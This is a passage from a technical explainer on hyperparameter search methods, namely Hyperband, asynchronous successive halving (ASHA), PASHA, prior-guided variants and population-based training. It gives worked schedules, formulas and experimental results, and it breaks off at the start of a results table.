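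Hyperband's brackets don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel on different workers. A single bracket is harder to spread across workers because fewer runs remain after each rung. Suppose the most aggressive bracket in the table has 81 workers, and its runs resume after each promotion. All 81 workers train for one epoch, then 27 for two epochs, nine for six, three for 18 and one for the last 54. The bracket takes 81 epochs of wall-clock time, the same as a single full run, but the parallel efficiency is only 4.5 percent. With three workers, it takes 135 epochs at an efficiency of 73 percent. If trials differ in length, each round of promotions is also delayed until the slowest trial in the rung finishes.

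### How much faster Hyperband was

Li and colleagues first tested the schedule in the table on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, searching over its learning rate, its batch size and the sizes of two layers. Over 70 repetitions, bracket 3 gave the best results on average. Hyperband did almost as well without requiring anyone to choose a bracket in advance, and it beat random search.

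In their main experiments, Li and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of a larger image-recognition network on three data sets: small photographs of objects, rotated digits on photographic backgrounds, and house numbers from street photographs. They gave each search a budget equal to 50 full runs and repeated it ten times. The methods they compared with Hyperband included random search and three model-guided programs: Spearmint, which uses Gaussian processes; the tree-structured Parzen estimator; and SMAC, which predicts losses with decision trees. They also tested a version of SMAC that stops a run if its extrapolated loss curve is unlikely to beat the best result so far.

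Hyperband was more than ten times as fast as every other method on the object photographs. On the digits, it was more than ten times as fast as the methods without early stopping and five times as fast as SMAC with early stopping. On the house numbers, it found a good configuration sooner, but SMAC with early stopping did better overall. Across the three data sets, Hyperband was over 20 times as fast as random search. It also consistently outperformed random search that was given twice the budget, which is roughly equivalent to running random search on twice as many workers for the same time.

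The resource can also be the number of training examples. Li and colleagues tested this in another experiment by tuning a kernel classifier, a relative of the support vector machine. Hyperband finished its first bracket of more than 250 configurations in about 20 minutes. The other methods had tried three configurations by then, and on average they didn't reach the same error in 12 hours. Li and colleagues reported that Hyperband was 30 times faster than Bayesian optimization and 70 times faster than random search. Part of the reason is that this classifier's training time grows with the square of the number of examples, so a run on a tenth of the data takes about a hundredth of the time.

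When training time grows in proportion to the resource, Hyperband can be at most R/(⌊log_η R⌋ + 1) times as fast as random search, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This limit is about 16 for the schedule in the table and was about 50 in most of the experiments. The actual speed-up also depends on how rare good configurations are. On a classification task with only three hyperparameters, Hyperband was just six times as fast as random search.

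Hyperband's gain disappeared in a test on 117 mostly small data sets. Each search had one hour and 110 hyperparameters, covering the choice of classifier and data preparation. Bayesian optimization ranked above Hyperband on test error, and random search with twice the budget ranked above both. Many of the models trained in seconds, so starting a run took longer than the training time Hyperband could save. Hyperband ranked first, by a very small margin, on the 21 data sets where smaller samples noticeably shortened training. Test error nearly always differed by less than half a percentage point between methods.

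### The most aggressive bracket often won

In all their experiments except the small digit network and the 117 data sets, Li and colleagues got better results by repeating the most aggressive bracket than by running all of Hyperband. "In hindsight, we should have just run bracket s=4," they wrote. They had no way to know this beforehand, and the digit network shows that the most aggressive bracket isn't always the better choice.

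In a one-worker test from Li and colleagues' later work on ASHA, successive halving with a single aggressive bracket slightly outperformed Hyperband on one of two image tasks. For their commercial tuning software, they chose an η of 4 and a first cut as early as R/256. By default, the software runs only the three most aggressive of five possible brackets, and the most aggressive one receives about 70 percent of the configurations.

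This evidence comes mostly from small image networks, and the experiments didn't establish how early is too early to stop. In the Hyperband experiments, the most aggressive bracket already used the shortest runs the setup allowed. Li and colleagues also warn about configurations that learn much more slowly but end up better, such as networks with more layers or a different schedule for lowering the learning rate. Stopping early removes these configurations, and how much that hurts the search depends on how often rankings change during training.

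Some hyperparameters cause a similar problem because their best value depends on the amount of training or data. For example, the decision trees in a random forest should be deeper when there is more data, so the best depth on a small sample is too shallow for the full set. Li and colleagues suggest replacing such settings with ones that depend less on these amounts, such as the minimum number of examples in each leaf of a tree. Their kernel classifier summed the error over all the training examples, so they increased the penalty on large weights in proportion to the number of examples to keep the balance between the two constant.

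### Using prior knowledge to stop sooner

Ordinary successive halving treats all configurations as equally promising at the start, but an engineer may already know from experience or earlier searches on similar tasks that some are more promising than others. In *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026) calculated how much training this knowledge can save.

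In their method, the engineer gives each configuration an expected final score, called its prior, and a single number σ₀ for how uncertain these expectations are. The search trains the configurations as usual, but after each round it fits a Gaussian process to each one's learning curve and predicts its score after full training. It keeps the half with the best predictions. It also checks whether it can end the whole search and return the current leader. It does so once the training used so far reaches

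max over j of (4mV/Dⱼ²) × [ln(m(K − 2)/δ) − PⱼDⱼ/(2σ₀²)].

K is the number of configurations at the start, m the number of rounds, V the total variance of the predictions and δ the allowed chance of failure. Dⱼ is the leader's predicted advantage over configuration j, and Pⱼ is its advantage in the prior. The engineer sets a tolerance ε, and any configuration within ε of the best counts as a success, so Dⱼ never goes below ε. The logarithm represents the evidence needed without prior knowledge. The last term reduces that amount when the leader is also ahead in the prior, and increases it when the leader is behind.

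The amount of training required depends heavily on the engineer's stated confidence. Suppose there are 256 configurations, eight rounds and a permitted failure rate of 5 percent, which makes the logarithm about 10.6. If the leader's advantage over its closest rival is 0.1 in the predictions and 0.5 in the prior, a σ₀ of 0.1 reduces the required training by 24 percent, and a σ₀ of 0.05 reduces it by 94 percent.

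This rule's guarantee assumes that the predictions become accurate as training continues and that the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. Hennig and colleagues say the guarantee may fail if the Gaussian process has the wrong form for the learning curves, or if the resource is the amount of data, because the noise then changes with the sample size.

Hennig and colleagues tested the method with 256 configurations on artificial learning curves and on LCBench, a benchmark of neural-network training curves. The most informative prior cut training by roughly 80 percent on the artificial curves and 35 percent on LCBench, with almost no loss of quality. But they built this prior from the true final ranking of the configurations, which no engineer would have. A noisier prior, centred on the true final scores, also saved training, while one that gave every configuration the same score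 saved almost none. Because both useful priors relied on the true results, the experiments give little evidence of how much training ordinary experience would save.

The method limits its budget to that of ordinary successive halving, so a misleading prior can't make the search exceed it. In the main tests, the method also recovered from a prior that reversed the true ranking. But when Hennig and colleagues added their stopping rule to Hyperband, only about 12 percent of searches with the reversed prior ended within the tolerance of the best configuration, fewer than with any other prior. The proof uses the advantage of the best configuration, but a real search has to use the current leader's, so the rule can end the search too soon if the prior and the early predictions favour the same wrong configuration.

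Engineers are more likely to know roughly which settings work than how 256 random configurations will rank. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) presents PriMO, a method that uses this knowledge. The engineer gives PriMO a probability distribution over the search space that describes where the best settings probably lie. PriMO starts with an asynchronous form of successive halving, then passes the fully trained configurations to a Bayesian optimization model. When the model scores new candidates, PriMO multiplies each score by the engineer's probability density raised to the power exp(−k²/d), where k is the number of configurations the model has already chosen and d is the number of hyperparameters.

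The engineer's influence therefore fades quickly. With four hyperparameters, the power falls from 1 to 0.37 after two choices and to 0.02 after four. PriMO also makes a quarter of its choices without the prior, which helps it recover when the prior is wrong. Basu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on eight tasks that balanced validation error against training cost, each with a budget equivalent to 20 full runs.

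## Asynchronous successive halving

Ordinary successive halving can't promote any configuration until every trial on the rung has finished, so one slow trial can leave the rest of the cluster idle. Asynchronous successive halving, or ASHA, promotes a configuration as soon as the results so far put it among the best. This keeps every worker busy, but ASHA also promotes some configurations that later results show to be mediocre.

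### One slow trial on three workers

A trial that takes much longer than the others is a straggler. Suppose a team runs nine configurations, A to I, on three workers. The rungs are at one, three and nine epochs, η is 3, and promoted runs resume where they stopped. Each epoch takes one hour, except for F, a large network whose epochs take five hours.

| Hours | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
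| 0–1 | A | B | C |
| 1–2 | D | E | F |
| 2–3 | G | H | F |
| 3–4 | I | idle | F |
| 4–6 | idle | idle | F |
| 6–8 | E (to 3 epochs) | G (to 3 epochs) | I (to 3 epochs) |
| 8–14 | E (to 9 epochs) | idle | idle |

Workers 1 and 2 are idle for a combined five hours while they wait for F, which performs poorly and is not promoted. The search produces its first fully trained configuration after 14 hours, but would have taken 11 if F had been as fast as the others.

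Most programs fill such gaps by starting the next round of trials early, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Asynchronous Successive Halving* explains. This keeps the workers busy, but E still waits until hour 6 for its promotion. Li and colleagues add that each bracket promotes its trials separately, so running more brackets doesn't make the choice within any of them more accurate.

Configurations wait longer when rungs are larger. *Asynchronous Successive Halving*, a tutorial for the open-source tuning library Syne Tune, describes a search that starts 243 configurations with η = 3. No configuration can train past 27 epochs, however good it looks, until the program has finished 243 runs of 1 epoch, 81 of 3, 27 of 9 and 9 of 27.

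### What a free worker does next

ASHA has no fixed rung sizes. Each rung is a growing list of results, and whenever a worker becomes free, the program takes these steps:

1. Go through the rungs from the highest to the lowest, leaving out configurations that have already received R.
2. On a rung with m results, find the best ⌊m/η⌋ configurations. If the program has not yet promoted one of them, promote it and stop looking.
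3. If no rung has a configuration to promote, draw a new one at random and start it on the lowest rung.

The worker therefore always has something to do. Suppose the losses after one epoch are 2.9 for A, 2.6 for B, 2.8 for C, 2.7 for D, 2.4 for E, 3.1 for F, 2.5 for G, 3.0 for H and 2.3 for I. On the same three workers, ASHA's first twelve decisions are:

| Decision | Hour | Results on the lowest rung | Best third so far | Action |
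|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | none | Start A, B and C |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | B | Promote B |
| 5, 6 | 1 | 3 | B | Start D and E |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | E | Promote E |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | E | Start F |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | E | Start G |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | E, G | Promote G |
| 11 | 4 | 6 | E, G | Start H |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | E, G | Start I |

At hour 6, B, E and G have trained for three epochs, so the middle rung has enough results for a promotion. If E has the lowest loss there, it goes on to nine epochs and finishes at hour 12. The other free worker promotes I, which has just recorded the lowest loss on the bottom rung. F is still in its first epoch, but no worker has to wait for it.

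B should not have been promoted. It was the best of the first three configurations but only the fourth best of all nine, and its promotion used two hours of one worker's time.

### Time to the first fully trained configuration

Li and colleagues calculate how soon ASHA can deliver a finished model when it has enough workers. Take nine workers, η = 3 and R = 9, and suppose that all configurations train at the same speed. The nine workers train nine configurations for one epoch each, which takes a ninth of a full run. Three of these then train to three epochs, and the best of the three trains to nine. If each promoted configuration has to start again from the beginning, the total is

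1/9 + 3/9 + 9/9 = 13/9 of a full run.

If the program saves its models in checkpoint files and resumes from them, the last two steps need only two and six more epochs. The total is then 1/9 + 2/9 + 6/9, or one full run.

The simplest way to use nine workers would be to run a separate copy of successive halving on each. Each copy takes 27 epochs (three full runs) to produce its first result, or 21 epochs (two and a third full runs) if it resumes training from checkpoints.

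For other settings, the time without checkpoints is less than 1 + 1/η + 1/η² + … full runs. This sum is 2 when η is 2, 1.5 when it is 3 and about 1.33 when it is 4. Finishing within this time takes R/r workers, where r is the resource at the first comparison, so a search that makes its first comparison at R/256 needs 256 workers.

The gain in this calculation comes from spreading one bracket over nine workers. Synchronous successive halving on nine equally fast workers would also take 13/9 as long as a full run, but it would use only 27 of the 117 worker-epochs available in that time. ASHA would use the other 90 to train more configurations.

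### Why wrong promotions become rarer

A wrong promotion, like B's, moves up a configuration that turns out not to be in the best 1/η of its rung. Li and colleagues expect about √n wrong promotions among n results on the lowest rung. The program has to estimate the loss that separates the best 1/η from the rest, and with n random results, the share of configurations below its estimate typically differs from 1/η by about 1/√n, which amounts to √n configurations. That is about 10 wrong promotions in 100 results (10 percent) and 100 in 10,000 (1 percent).

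They offer this as an intuition, not a proof. The argument uses a theorem about independent random draws, but configurations on higher rungs are not independent, because they were promoted for outperforming others. Li and colleagues expect this to matter little. The argument also assumes that results arrive in random order. If small networks finish first and tend to be worse, the standard for promotion stays too low for longer than the formula implies. Salinas and colleagues describe the same weakness, in which some configurations continue because they were compared with poor ones.

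A logged run from November 2026 in Dive into Deep Learning contains a likely example. The program tuned a small image classifier for up to ten epochs per trial, using a version of ASHA that stops weak trials instead of pausing them. The second configuration to start ran for all ten epochs and ended with a loss of 1.26. Much later, the program stopped the fiftieth configuration after four epochs, when its loss was already 0.96.

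Li and colleagues measured how much these mistakes hurt the results overall by running ASHA on a single worker, where asynchronous promotion saves no waiting time. They tuned two image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and repeated each search ten times. ASHA and ordinary successive halving performed about equally on both networks. Zhang and colleagues report that with several workers, the time saved by asynchronous promotion usually far outweighs the loss from worse decisions.

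Engineers can reduce early mistakes by requiring more trials to complete a rung before any of them can move up. Optuna, a widely used tuning library, has a setting for this minimum number of trials, which defaults to zero.

### A tenfold speed-up on 25 workers

Li and colleagues next ran each of the two CIFAR-10 tasks five times on 25 workers, for 150 minutes each time. The first task kept the network's design fixed. The second also varied the number of layers and their width, so training times differed greatly. A full training run took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes.

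On the first task, ASHA tried more than 1,000 configurations in just over 40 minutes. It reached an error rate below 21 percent in roughly the time of one full training run, compared with nearly 400 minutes on one worker, for a speed-up of about 10 and a parallel efficiency of 40 percent. On the second task, the time to get below 23 percent fell from about 700 minutes to under 25, a speed-up of at least 28. With 25 workers, a speed-up above 25 is probably partly due to chance, because the times are averages over only a few random searches.

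Li and colleagues write in their abstract that ASHA "scales linearly with the number of workers", but it did so only on the second task. They attribute the weaker scaling on the first task to its simplicity, because a few hundred configurations were enough to find a good one. The length of a full run also seems to have limited the speed-up. Linear scaling would have cut the search from 400 minutes to 16, but training one model took about 40. Dividing the one-worker time by the length of a full run gives a rough ceiling on the useful number of workers, about 10 for the first task and 23 for the second. A search can slightly exceed this ceiling if a configuration reaches the target before its training ends.

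ASHA found a good configuration 1.5 times as fast as synchronous successive halving and BOHB on the first task, though BOHB's final configuration was slightly better. ASHA's lead was larger on the second task, where synchronous methods often had to wait for stragglers. BOHB uses a model of earlier results to choose configurations, and on this task it did worse than synchronous halving with random draws. It tended to choose networks that took long to train, so fewer of its trials finished in time. Population-based training (PBT) trains a group of models side by side and copies the better ones over the worse. It did clearly worse than ASHA on the first task and roughly matched it on the second.

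To study delays separately, Li and colleagues simulated searches with 256 configurations on 25 workers. They lengthened each run by a random factor and gave it a fixed chance of failing in each unit of time. With a failure rate of 0.1 percent per unit, a run of 256 units has only a 77 percent chance of finishing. When training times varied a lot, ASHA completed many more full runs than the synchronous method. When failures were also common, it completed its first full run much sooner.

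### Network designs and a test with 500 workers

Two further tests used 16 workers to search for network designs, with up to 300 epochs per configuration and four repetitions. For image recognition, ASHA found a design with a test error below 10 percent nearly twice as fast as synchronous halving and BOHB. The final errors were close, at 3.24 percent for ASHA, 3.36 for BOHB and 3.42 for synchronous halving. The second test searched for language models and measured their perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is lower when the model predicts the next word better. ASHA reached 63.5, compared with 64.2 for BOHB and 64.3 for synchronous halving. PBT could not be used in these tests because weights from one network design don't fit another.

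In their largest experiment, Li and colleagues used 500 workers to tune nine hyperparameters of an LSTM, an older type of language model, on a standard collection of newspaper text. They compared ASHA with Vizier, Google's internal tuning service, which uses a model of earlier results to choose configurations. ASHA found good configurations in about the time it takes to complete one full training run. Averaged over five repetitions, it reached a perplexity below 80 about three times as fast as Vizier.

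Vizier ran without early stopping in this test. Li and colleagues left out the early-stopping results because Vizier's developers had told them about a bug in that part of the code. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that Vizier's early-stopping rules usually make a search about three times as fast, so working rules might have removed most of ASHA's lead. Configurations with perplexity far above the average also distorted Vizier's model, and capping the scores at 1,000 did not solve the problem. ASHA uses only the order of the results, so extreme values do not affect it.

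The best model from ASHA had a test perplexity of 76.6, while the 2014 paper that introduced this LSTM design reported 78.4 for its large version. The difference probably overstates ASHA's improvement a little. The appendix lists only training and test text for this task, which suggests that the search chose the best model using the same test text that produced the final score.

Li and colleagues also tested asynchronous Hyperband, which runs several brackets of ASHA that make their first cuts at different points in training. It started more slowly than the most aggressive bracket alone and caught up after about one and a half full runs. Many programs assign each new trial to a bracket at random, favoring the aggressive ones. In Syne Tune's example with six brackets, 59 percent of trials are first compared after one epoch, and about 1 percent train for all 200 epochs without being compared.

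### Stopping trials instead of pausing them

In the version Li and colleagues published, every trial pauses when it reaches a rung, and a free worker may resume it later. Much of today's software uses a simpler version. When a trial reaches a rung, the program compares it with the results recorded there so far. A trial in the best 1/η continues immediately, and any other trial stops permanently.

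The pausing version holds the first trials to reach a rung until there are enough others for a comparison, while the stopping version lets them keep running. According to Syne Tune, pausing works best when trials save checkpoints that any worker can load, and stopping needs a system that can end a job at any moment and quickly start another.

Klein, Tiao and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Asynchronous Hyperparameter and Neural Architecture Search*, compared the stopping and pausing versions. The two performed equally well on a small network for tabular data. In a search over image-network designs with eight workers, the stopping version found good results sooner, and it didn't end up behind in any of the experiments. But the program they used restarted every promoted configuration from the beginning. With η = 3, restarting can add almost half to the training of a configuration that reaches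 the full training length, while the stopping version never repeats any training. Their results therefore don't show how the pausing version would have performed with checkpoints.

Stopping by rank can also fail when many trials have the same score. In the classifier example from Dive into Deep Learning, networks with a low learning rate often hadn't begun to learn after two epochs. Each of these networks assigned every picture to a single class out of ten, so its error was exactly 90 percent. If more than half the trials have this error, the median is also 90 percent. None of these trials is then worse than the median, so the program doesn't stop them. The example therefore ranks trials by validation loss, because losses almost never tie.

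### Defaults in current software

ASHA doesn't stop on its own, since a free worker can always start another configuration. Determined AI recommends ASHA as its default search method, and in its commercial version the user sets only the number of configurations and the maximum training for each. The three default brackets each get the same total amount of training. If promoted runs restart and there are no wrong promotions, 1,000 configurations take about as much training as 41 full runs. Determined AI's older manual, *Hyperparameter Search*, recommends at least 500 configurations to benefit from early stopping.

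The open-source libraries are simpler. Ray, a system for running programs on many machines, uses one bracket and an η of 4. It makes its first comparison after one unit of training and, with its default maximum of 100 units, makes later ones at 4, 16 and 64. According to Ray's *Tune Trial Schedulers (tune.schedulers)*, its developers chose one bracket after talking to the ASHA paper's authors. Syne Tune also uses one bracket, with an η of 3.

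Implementations of asynchronous successive halving can differ in when they stop a trial. In Ray's code, the second trial to reach a rung stops immediately if it is worse than the first. Klein and colleagues let every trial continue until the rung has η results.

Choosing when to make the first comparison needs more thought than choosing η. Syne Tune's *Asynchronous Successive Halving and Hyperband* warns that a late first comparison wastes training on hopeless configurations. If the comparison comes too early, the losses depend more on the random starting weights than on the settings, so the choice of which configurations to continue is close to random.

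Toward the end of a search, only a few configurations are still training and many workers are idle. Li and colleagues propose giving each remaining run several chips. They estimated that an image network that takes 24 days to train on one chip could be trained on up to 16 chips at an efficiency of at least 75 percent, which would cut the time to about two days.

### Ending the search when the ranking settles

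ASHA trains its best configurations up to R even if their order stopped changing long before. Bohdal, Balles and colleagues (2022) developed Progressive ASHA, or PASHA, which tries to detect when the order has stopped changing. It starts with two rungs and adds another only if the configurations rank differently on the top two. Once the search has tried a set number of configurations, the engineer trains the winner in full.

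Small random differences would make the two orders disagree almost every time, so PASHA treats configurations with nearly equal scores as tied. It estimates how close two scores must be to count as tied from pairs that swap places during training and then swap back, assuming these pairs are equally good. On one task, PASHA was 3.4 times as fast as ASHA with this rule, but only 1.1 times as fast when it required the two orders to match exactly.

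Bohdal and colleagues compared the methods using stored results from earlier training runs, with 256 configurations and four workers. They also included a very cheap alternative that trains every configuration for one epoch and picks the best. Each cell shows the accuracy of the chosen configuration after full training, then the search time:

| Task | ASHA | PASHA | One epoch each |
|---|---|---|---|
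| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 93.9%, 3.0 h | 93.6%, 1.3 h | 93.3%, 0.3 h |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 71.7%, 3.2 h | 71.8%, 0.9 h | 65.6%, 0.3 h |
| ImageNet16-120 (tiny photographs) | 45.6%, 8.8 h | 45.1%, 2.9 h | 41.4%, 1.0 h |
| German–English translation | 62.7%, 43.7 h | 62.0%, 2.8 h | 62.4%, 0.6 h |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 75.1%, 7.3 h | 73.4%, 3.8 h | 63.4%, 1.1 h |

PASHA's largest speedup over ASHA, about 15-fold, was on the translation task. But one epoch was enough to choose a good configuration there, and ASHA's time varied greatly between repetitions. On ImageNet, PASHA was less than twice as fast as ASHA and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

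The search times leave out the final training run, which takes about 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10. Bohdal and colleagues retrain the winner of every method because engineers often want a final model that has also learned from the validation examples. A team that keeps the model ASHA has already trained would wait 3.0 hours, compared with 2.6 hours for PASHA and its final run. PASHA also needs many rungs to be useful, and Bohdal and colleagues recommend setting R to at least 100 times the resource at the first comparison.

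### Comparisons by other researchers

ASHA is still a common baseline. Basu and colleagues included a version that balances several goals, such as accuracy and training cost. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, an October 2026 study of training language models on preference data, compares ASHA with four other search methods.

In *BBOmix* (2026), a benchmark of models that learn from biological data, ASHA reached low error with a tenth to a hundredth of the budget of comparable methods that train every configuration in full, and the final results were about the same. All the early-stopping methods, including BOHB, beat the one full-training method used as their reference. Versions of ASHA that use a model to choose configurations also did well, consistent with Salinas and colleagues' earlier finding that a well-calibrated model improves on ASHA's random draws.

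Klein and colleagues found that on the tabular task, with between one and 16 workers, their model-guided version usually reached a good result in about the same time as the random version with twice as many workers. They concluded that random draws are competitive only when there are plenty of workers.

Early stopping slowed the search in one of the ASHA experiments. On the image-network designs, ASHA with pausing beat synchronous Hyperband and BOHB, but it took much longer to find a reasonable design than random search without early stopping. Many random designs were decent, and results from fewer than 100 of the 200 epochs were a poor guide to the final ranking. ASHA therefore held back good designs and promoted some weak ones, while random search trained its first few to the end.

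Early comparisons may also have led to poor choices of configuration in *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026), which tuned programs that follow moving people in video. Two of the eight methods tested used Hyperband, with the number of video scenes as the resource, to drop weak configurations after a subset of the scenes. They needed less computation than their full-length counterparts but had the lowest scores of the eight. Neither used ASHA, but ASHA relies on the same kind of early comparison.

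One possible remedy is to promote configurations by their predicted final loss instead of their current loss, so that slow starters are kept. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that predict clicks, in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*. The method gave competitive results, but its prediction model first needed complete loss curves from fully trained configurations. Using that extra training for ordinary successive halving worked better. A team that already has complete curves from earlier searches could avoid much of the extra training.

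## Population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) trains a group of models and changes their settings during training, whereas ASHA keeps each configuration's settings fixed. Whenever PBT replaces a worse model with a copy of one of the better ones, it also slightly alters the copied settings. With one worker per model, the whole search takes about as long as a single training run.

### Four members and two rounds

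Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, called the group a population and gave every member the same loop:

1. Train for a set number of steps with the current settings.
2. Measure performance and record it where the other members can read it.
3. If the result is in the bottom 20 percent, copy the weights and settings of a random member from the top 20 percent.
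4. After copying, multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, or sometimes draw a new value from the original range. Return to step 1.

Members don't wait for each other, and no central program directs them. Step 2 can use any measure of quality, even one that training can't improve directly.

Suppose that a population has four members, that the worst copies the best after every ten epochs, and that only the learning rate varies:

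| Member | Rate, epochs 1–10 | Loss at 10 | Rate, epochs 11–20 | Loss at 20 | Rate from epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.012 (from C) | 2.1 | 0.012 |
| B | 0.03 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.001 | 2.9 | 0.001 | 2.6 | 0.0096 (from A) |

After ten epochs, A replaces its weights with C's and sets its learning rate to 1.2 times C's. At 20 epochs, A has the lowest loss, so D copies A's weights and sets its learning rate to 0.8 times A's. Three of the four members now have weights that come from C's first ten epochs of training.

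ASHA would have set A and D aside and given their workers other configurations, and any new ones would have started from untrained weights. PBT starts no new models after the beginning, so it tries far fewer settings from scratch, but it tests each new value on weights that have already been trained.

### A schedule instead of a configuration

If D wins, its weights will have trained at 0.01, then at 0.012, then at 0.0096. PBT therefore produces a trained model and a schedule of changing values, whereas ASHA looks for one set of values that works for a whole run. A schedule is often better than fixed values. In reinforcement learning, for example, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the situations it meets change as it improves, and the best settings can change with them. Jaderberg and colleagues trained game-playing programs with PBT's final values fixed from the start,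 and got worse results than with PBT.

They also traced the ancestry of every model in two of their experiments. In both, all the final models descended from a single initial model. A population of 80 therefore doesn't end with 80 independent models, and an unlucky feature of the common ancestor may survive in all of them.

A schedule found by PBT may not work on a new model trained from scratch. PBT chose each value for one particular set of weights, and a run with different starting weights may need each change earlier or later. The original model also benefited from selection, since PBT could replace an unlucky member at every comparison, while a replay trains only one model and has no others to replace it with.

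In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) trained new networks using schedules found by their own version of PBT. On three image-classification tasks, the new networks did as well as the originals. On Humanoid, where a simulated figure learns to run, the typical score fell from 9,272 to 6,939, and the results varied much more. But retraining with ASHA's best settings also lowered the score on this task by about 25 percent. Most of the drop therefore probably came from luck in the original winning runs, which any search would have favoured, rather than from a weakness specific to PBT's schedules.

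Basic PBT also can't tune the number or width of layers, because the weights of a layer with 512 units don't fit one with 1,024. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) presents BG-PBT, a version that can change the network's design during training. When it restarts with a new network, it uses distillation, which trains that network to imitate the old one. Chebykin and colleagues point out that engineers have to adapt the distillation procedure to each kind of task.

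### Games, translation and generated images

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on five sets of tasks:

| Task | Members | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels of a 3D game environment | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| 4 Atari games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| 6 StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
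| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and the Inception score rises when generated pictures are recognisable and varied. In the games, the baseline was random search with the same number of workers. The improvement in translation is small, but the baseline's settings there came from extensive manual tuning and Bayesian optimization. PBT found a similar learning-rate schedule on its own, which starts low, rises steeply and then declines gradually.

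One experiment tested the effects of copying weights and changing settings separately, using populations of 20 on four levels of the 3D environment. Full PBT, which does both, did best on three levels. On one maze level it scored 96, compared with 82 for random search, 82 when PBT only changed the settings and 74 when it only copied the weights.

DeepMind later used PBT in much larger game projects. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that PBT contributed to human-level play in Quake III Capture the Flag and grandmaster-level play in StarCraft II. Both results were published in 2019.

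### Quick gains and poor endings

PBT copies the members that are ahead now, which may not be the ones that would end up best. The learning rate is the clearest example. Lowering it usually improves a model immediately, but good schedules keep it high for much of training. A member that lowers its rate early therefore wins the next comparison and is copied, and the whole population may settle on a mediocre solution.

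*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) reports that new networks trained on the ImageNet photographs with PBT's schedules reached 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for a well-known hand-tuned schedule.

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated robot tasks. They trained 32 members and compared them every million steps. PBT roughly matched or beat random search on four of five tasks after 50 million steps, but did worse on four of the five after a billion. In one long Humanoid run, PBT cut the learning rate so far that the score stopped improving after 340 million of 3 billion steps.

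Copying can hurt performance even without tuning. Doulazmi and colleagues gave every member the same fixed settings and let PBT copy only weights. PBT beat 32 independent runs on some tasks but did worse on others, because repeated copying had left the population with too little variety to escape a poor solution.

### Rewarding the rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. The first group runs ordinary PBT. FIRE PBT judges members of the second group by how quickly their weights improve under the settings of the first group's best member, not by their current performance. To measure this, a separate worker called an evaluator copies a member's weights and trains them with those settings.

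Suppose the first group has moved to a low learning rate while the second still uses a high one. A member of the second group may look mediocre, but it gets a high score if the evaluator's copy of it gains accuracy quickly at a lower rate. If that copy is clearly improving faster than the first group's best member, the best member takes the copy's weights. The resulting model has trained at a high rate for a long time before moving to a low one. More groups can add earlier stages.

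The method assumes that when two networks perform equally well and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi and colleagues consider this a strong assumption.

On ImageNet, schedules from FIRE PBT gave 76.5 percent accuracy with 50 workers, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule, and 76.0 percent with 22 workers. FIRE PBT also learned faster and scored higher than PBT and random search on two simulated robot tasks. However, its extra measurements use a lot of compute. In the largest ImageNet experiment, 18 of the 50 workers were evaluators.

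### Choosing the new settings with a model

Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, kept PBT's copying but replaced the random changes to the settings. Their method, PB2, fits a Gaussian process to the improvement each member made between comparisons, giving older results less weight. A member that has just copied another then takes the settings x with the highest value of

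μ(x) + √β σ(x),

where μ is the predicted improvement, σ is the uncertainty and β sets how much the search favours uncertain settings. When several members need settings at once, PB2 lowers σ around those it has already assigned, which keeps the members apart.

The method comes with a bound on its regret. At each comparison, regret is the gap between the improvement from the best possible settings and the improvement from the best settings in the population. With B members and T comparisons, the total regret R satisfies, with high probability,

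R ≤ √(C T β (T/(NB) + 1)(γ + (NB)³ω)) + 2.

Here C is a constant, and ω, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the effect of the settings changes during training. N is the number of consecutive comparisons that the proof treats as a block, and γ is the most information that NB results can give about that effect. If ω is close to 0, N can be as large as T, and total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per comparison approaches zero. If the effect changes completely between comparisons, old results are useless and total regret can grow in proportion to T.

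But low regret doesn't guarantee a good final model. Suppose lowering the learning rate gains five points now and one later, while keeping it high gains three now and six later. Lowering it is better at the first comparison but gains six points in total instead of nine. The original proof treats the best total as the sum of the best individual improvements, although each choice changes the weights from which the next improvement starts. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) corrected the claim. Methods like PB2 approach the results of the schedule that takes the largest immediate gain each time, which may not be the best schedule.

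PB2's practical advantage is that it works with few members. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested it on four control tasks with populations of four, repeating each search ten times. The median best scores were:

| Task | Random search | PBT | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
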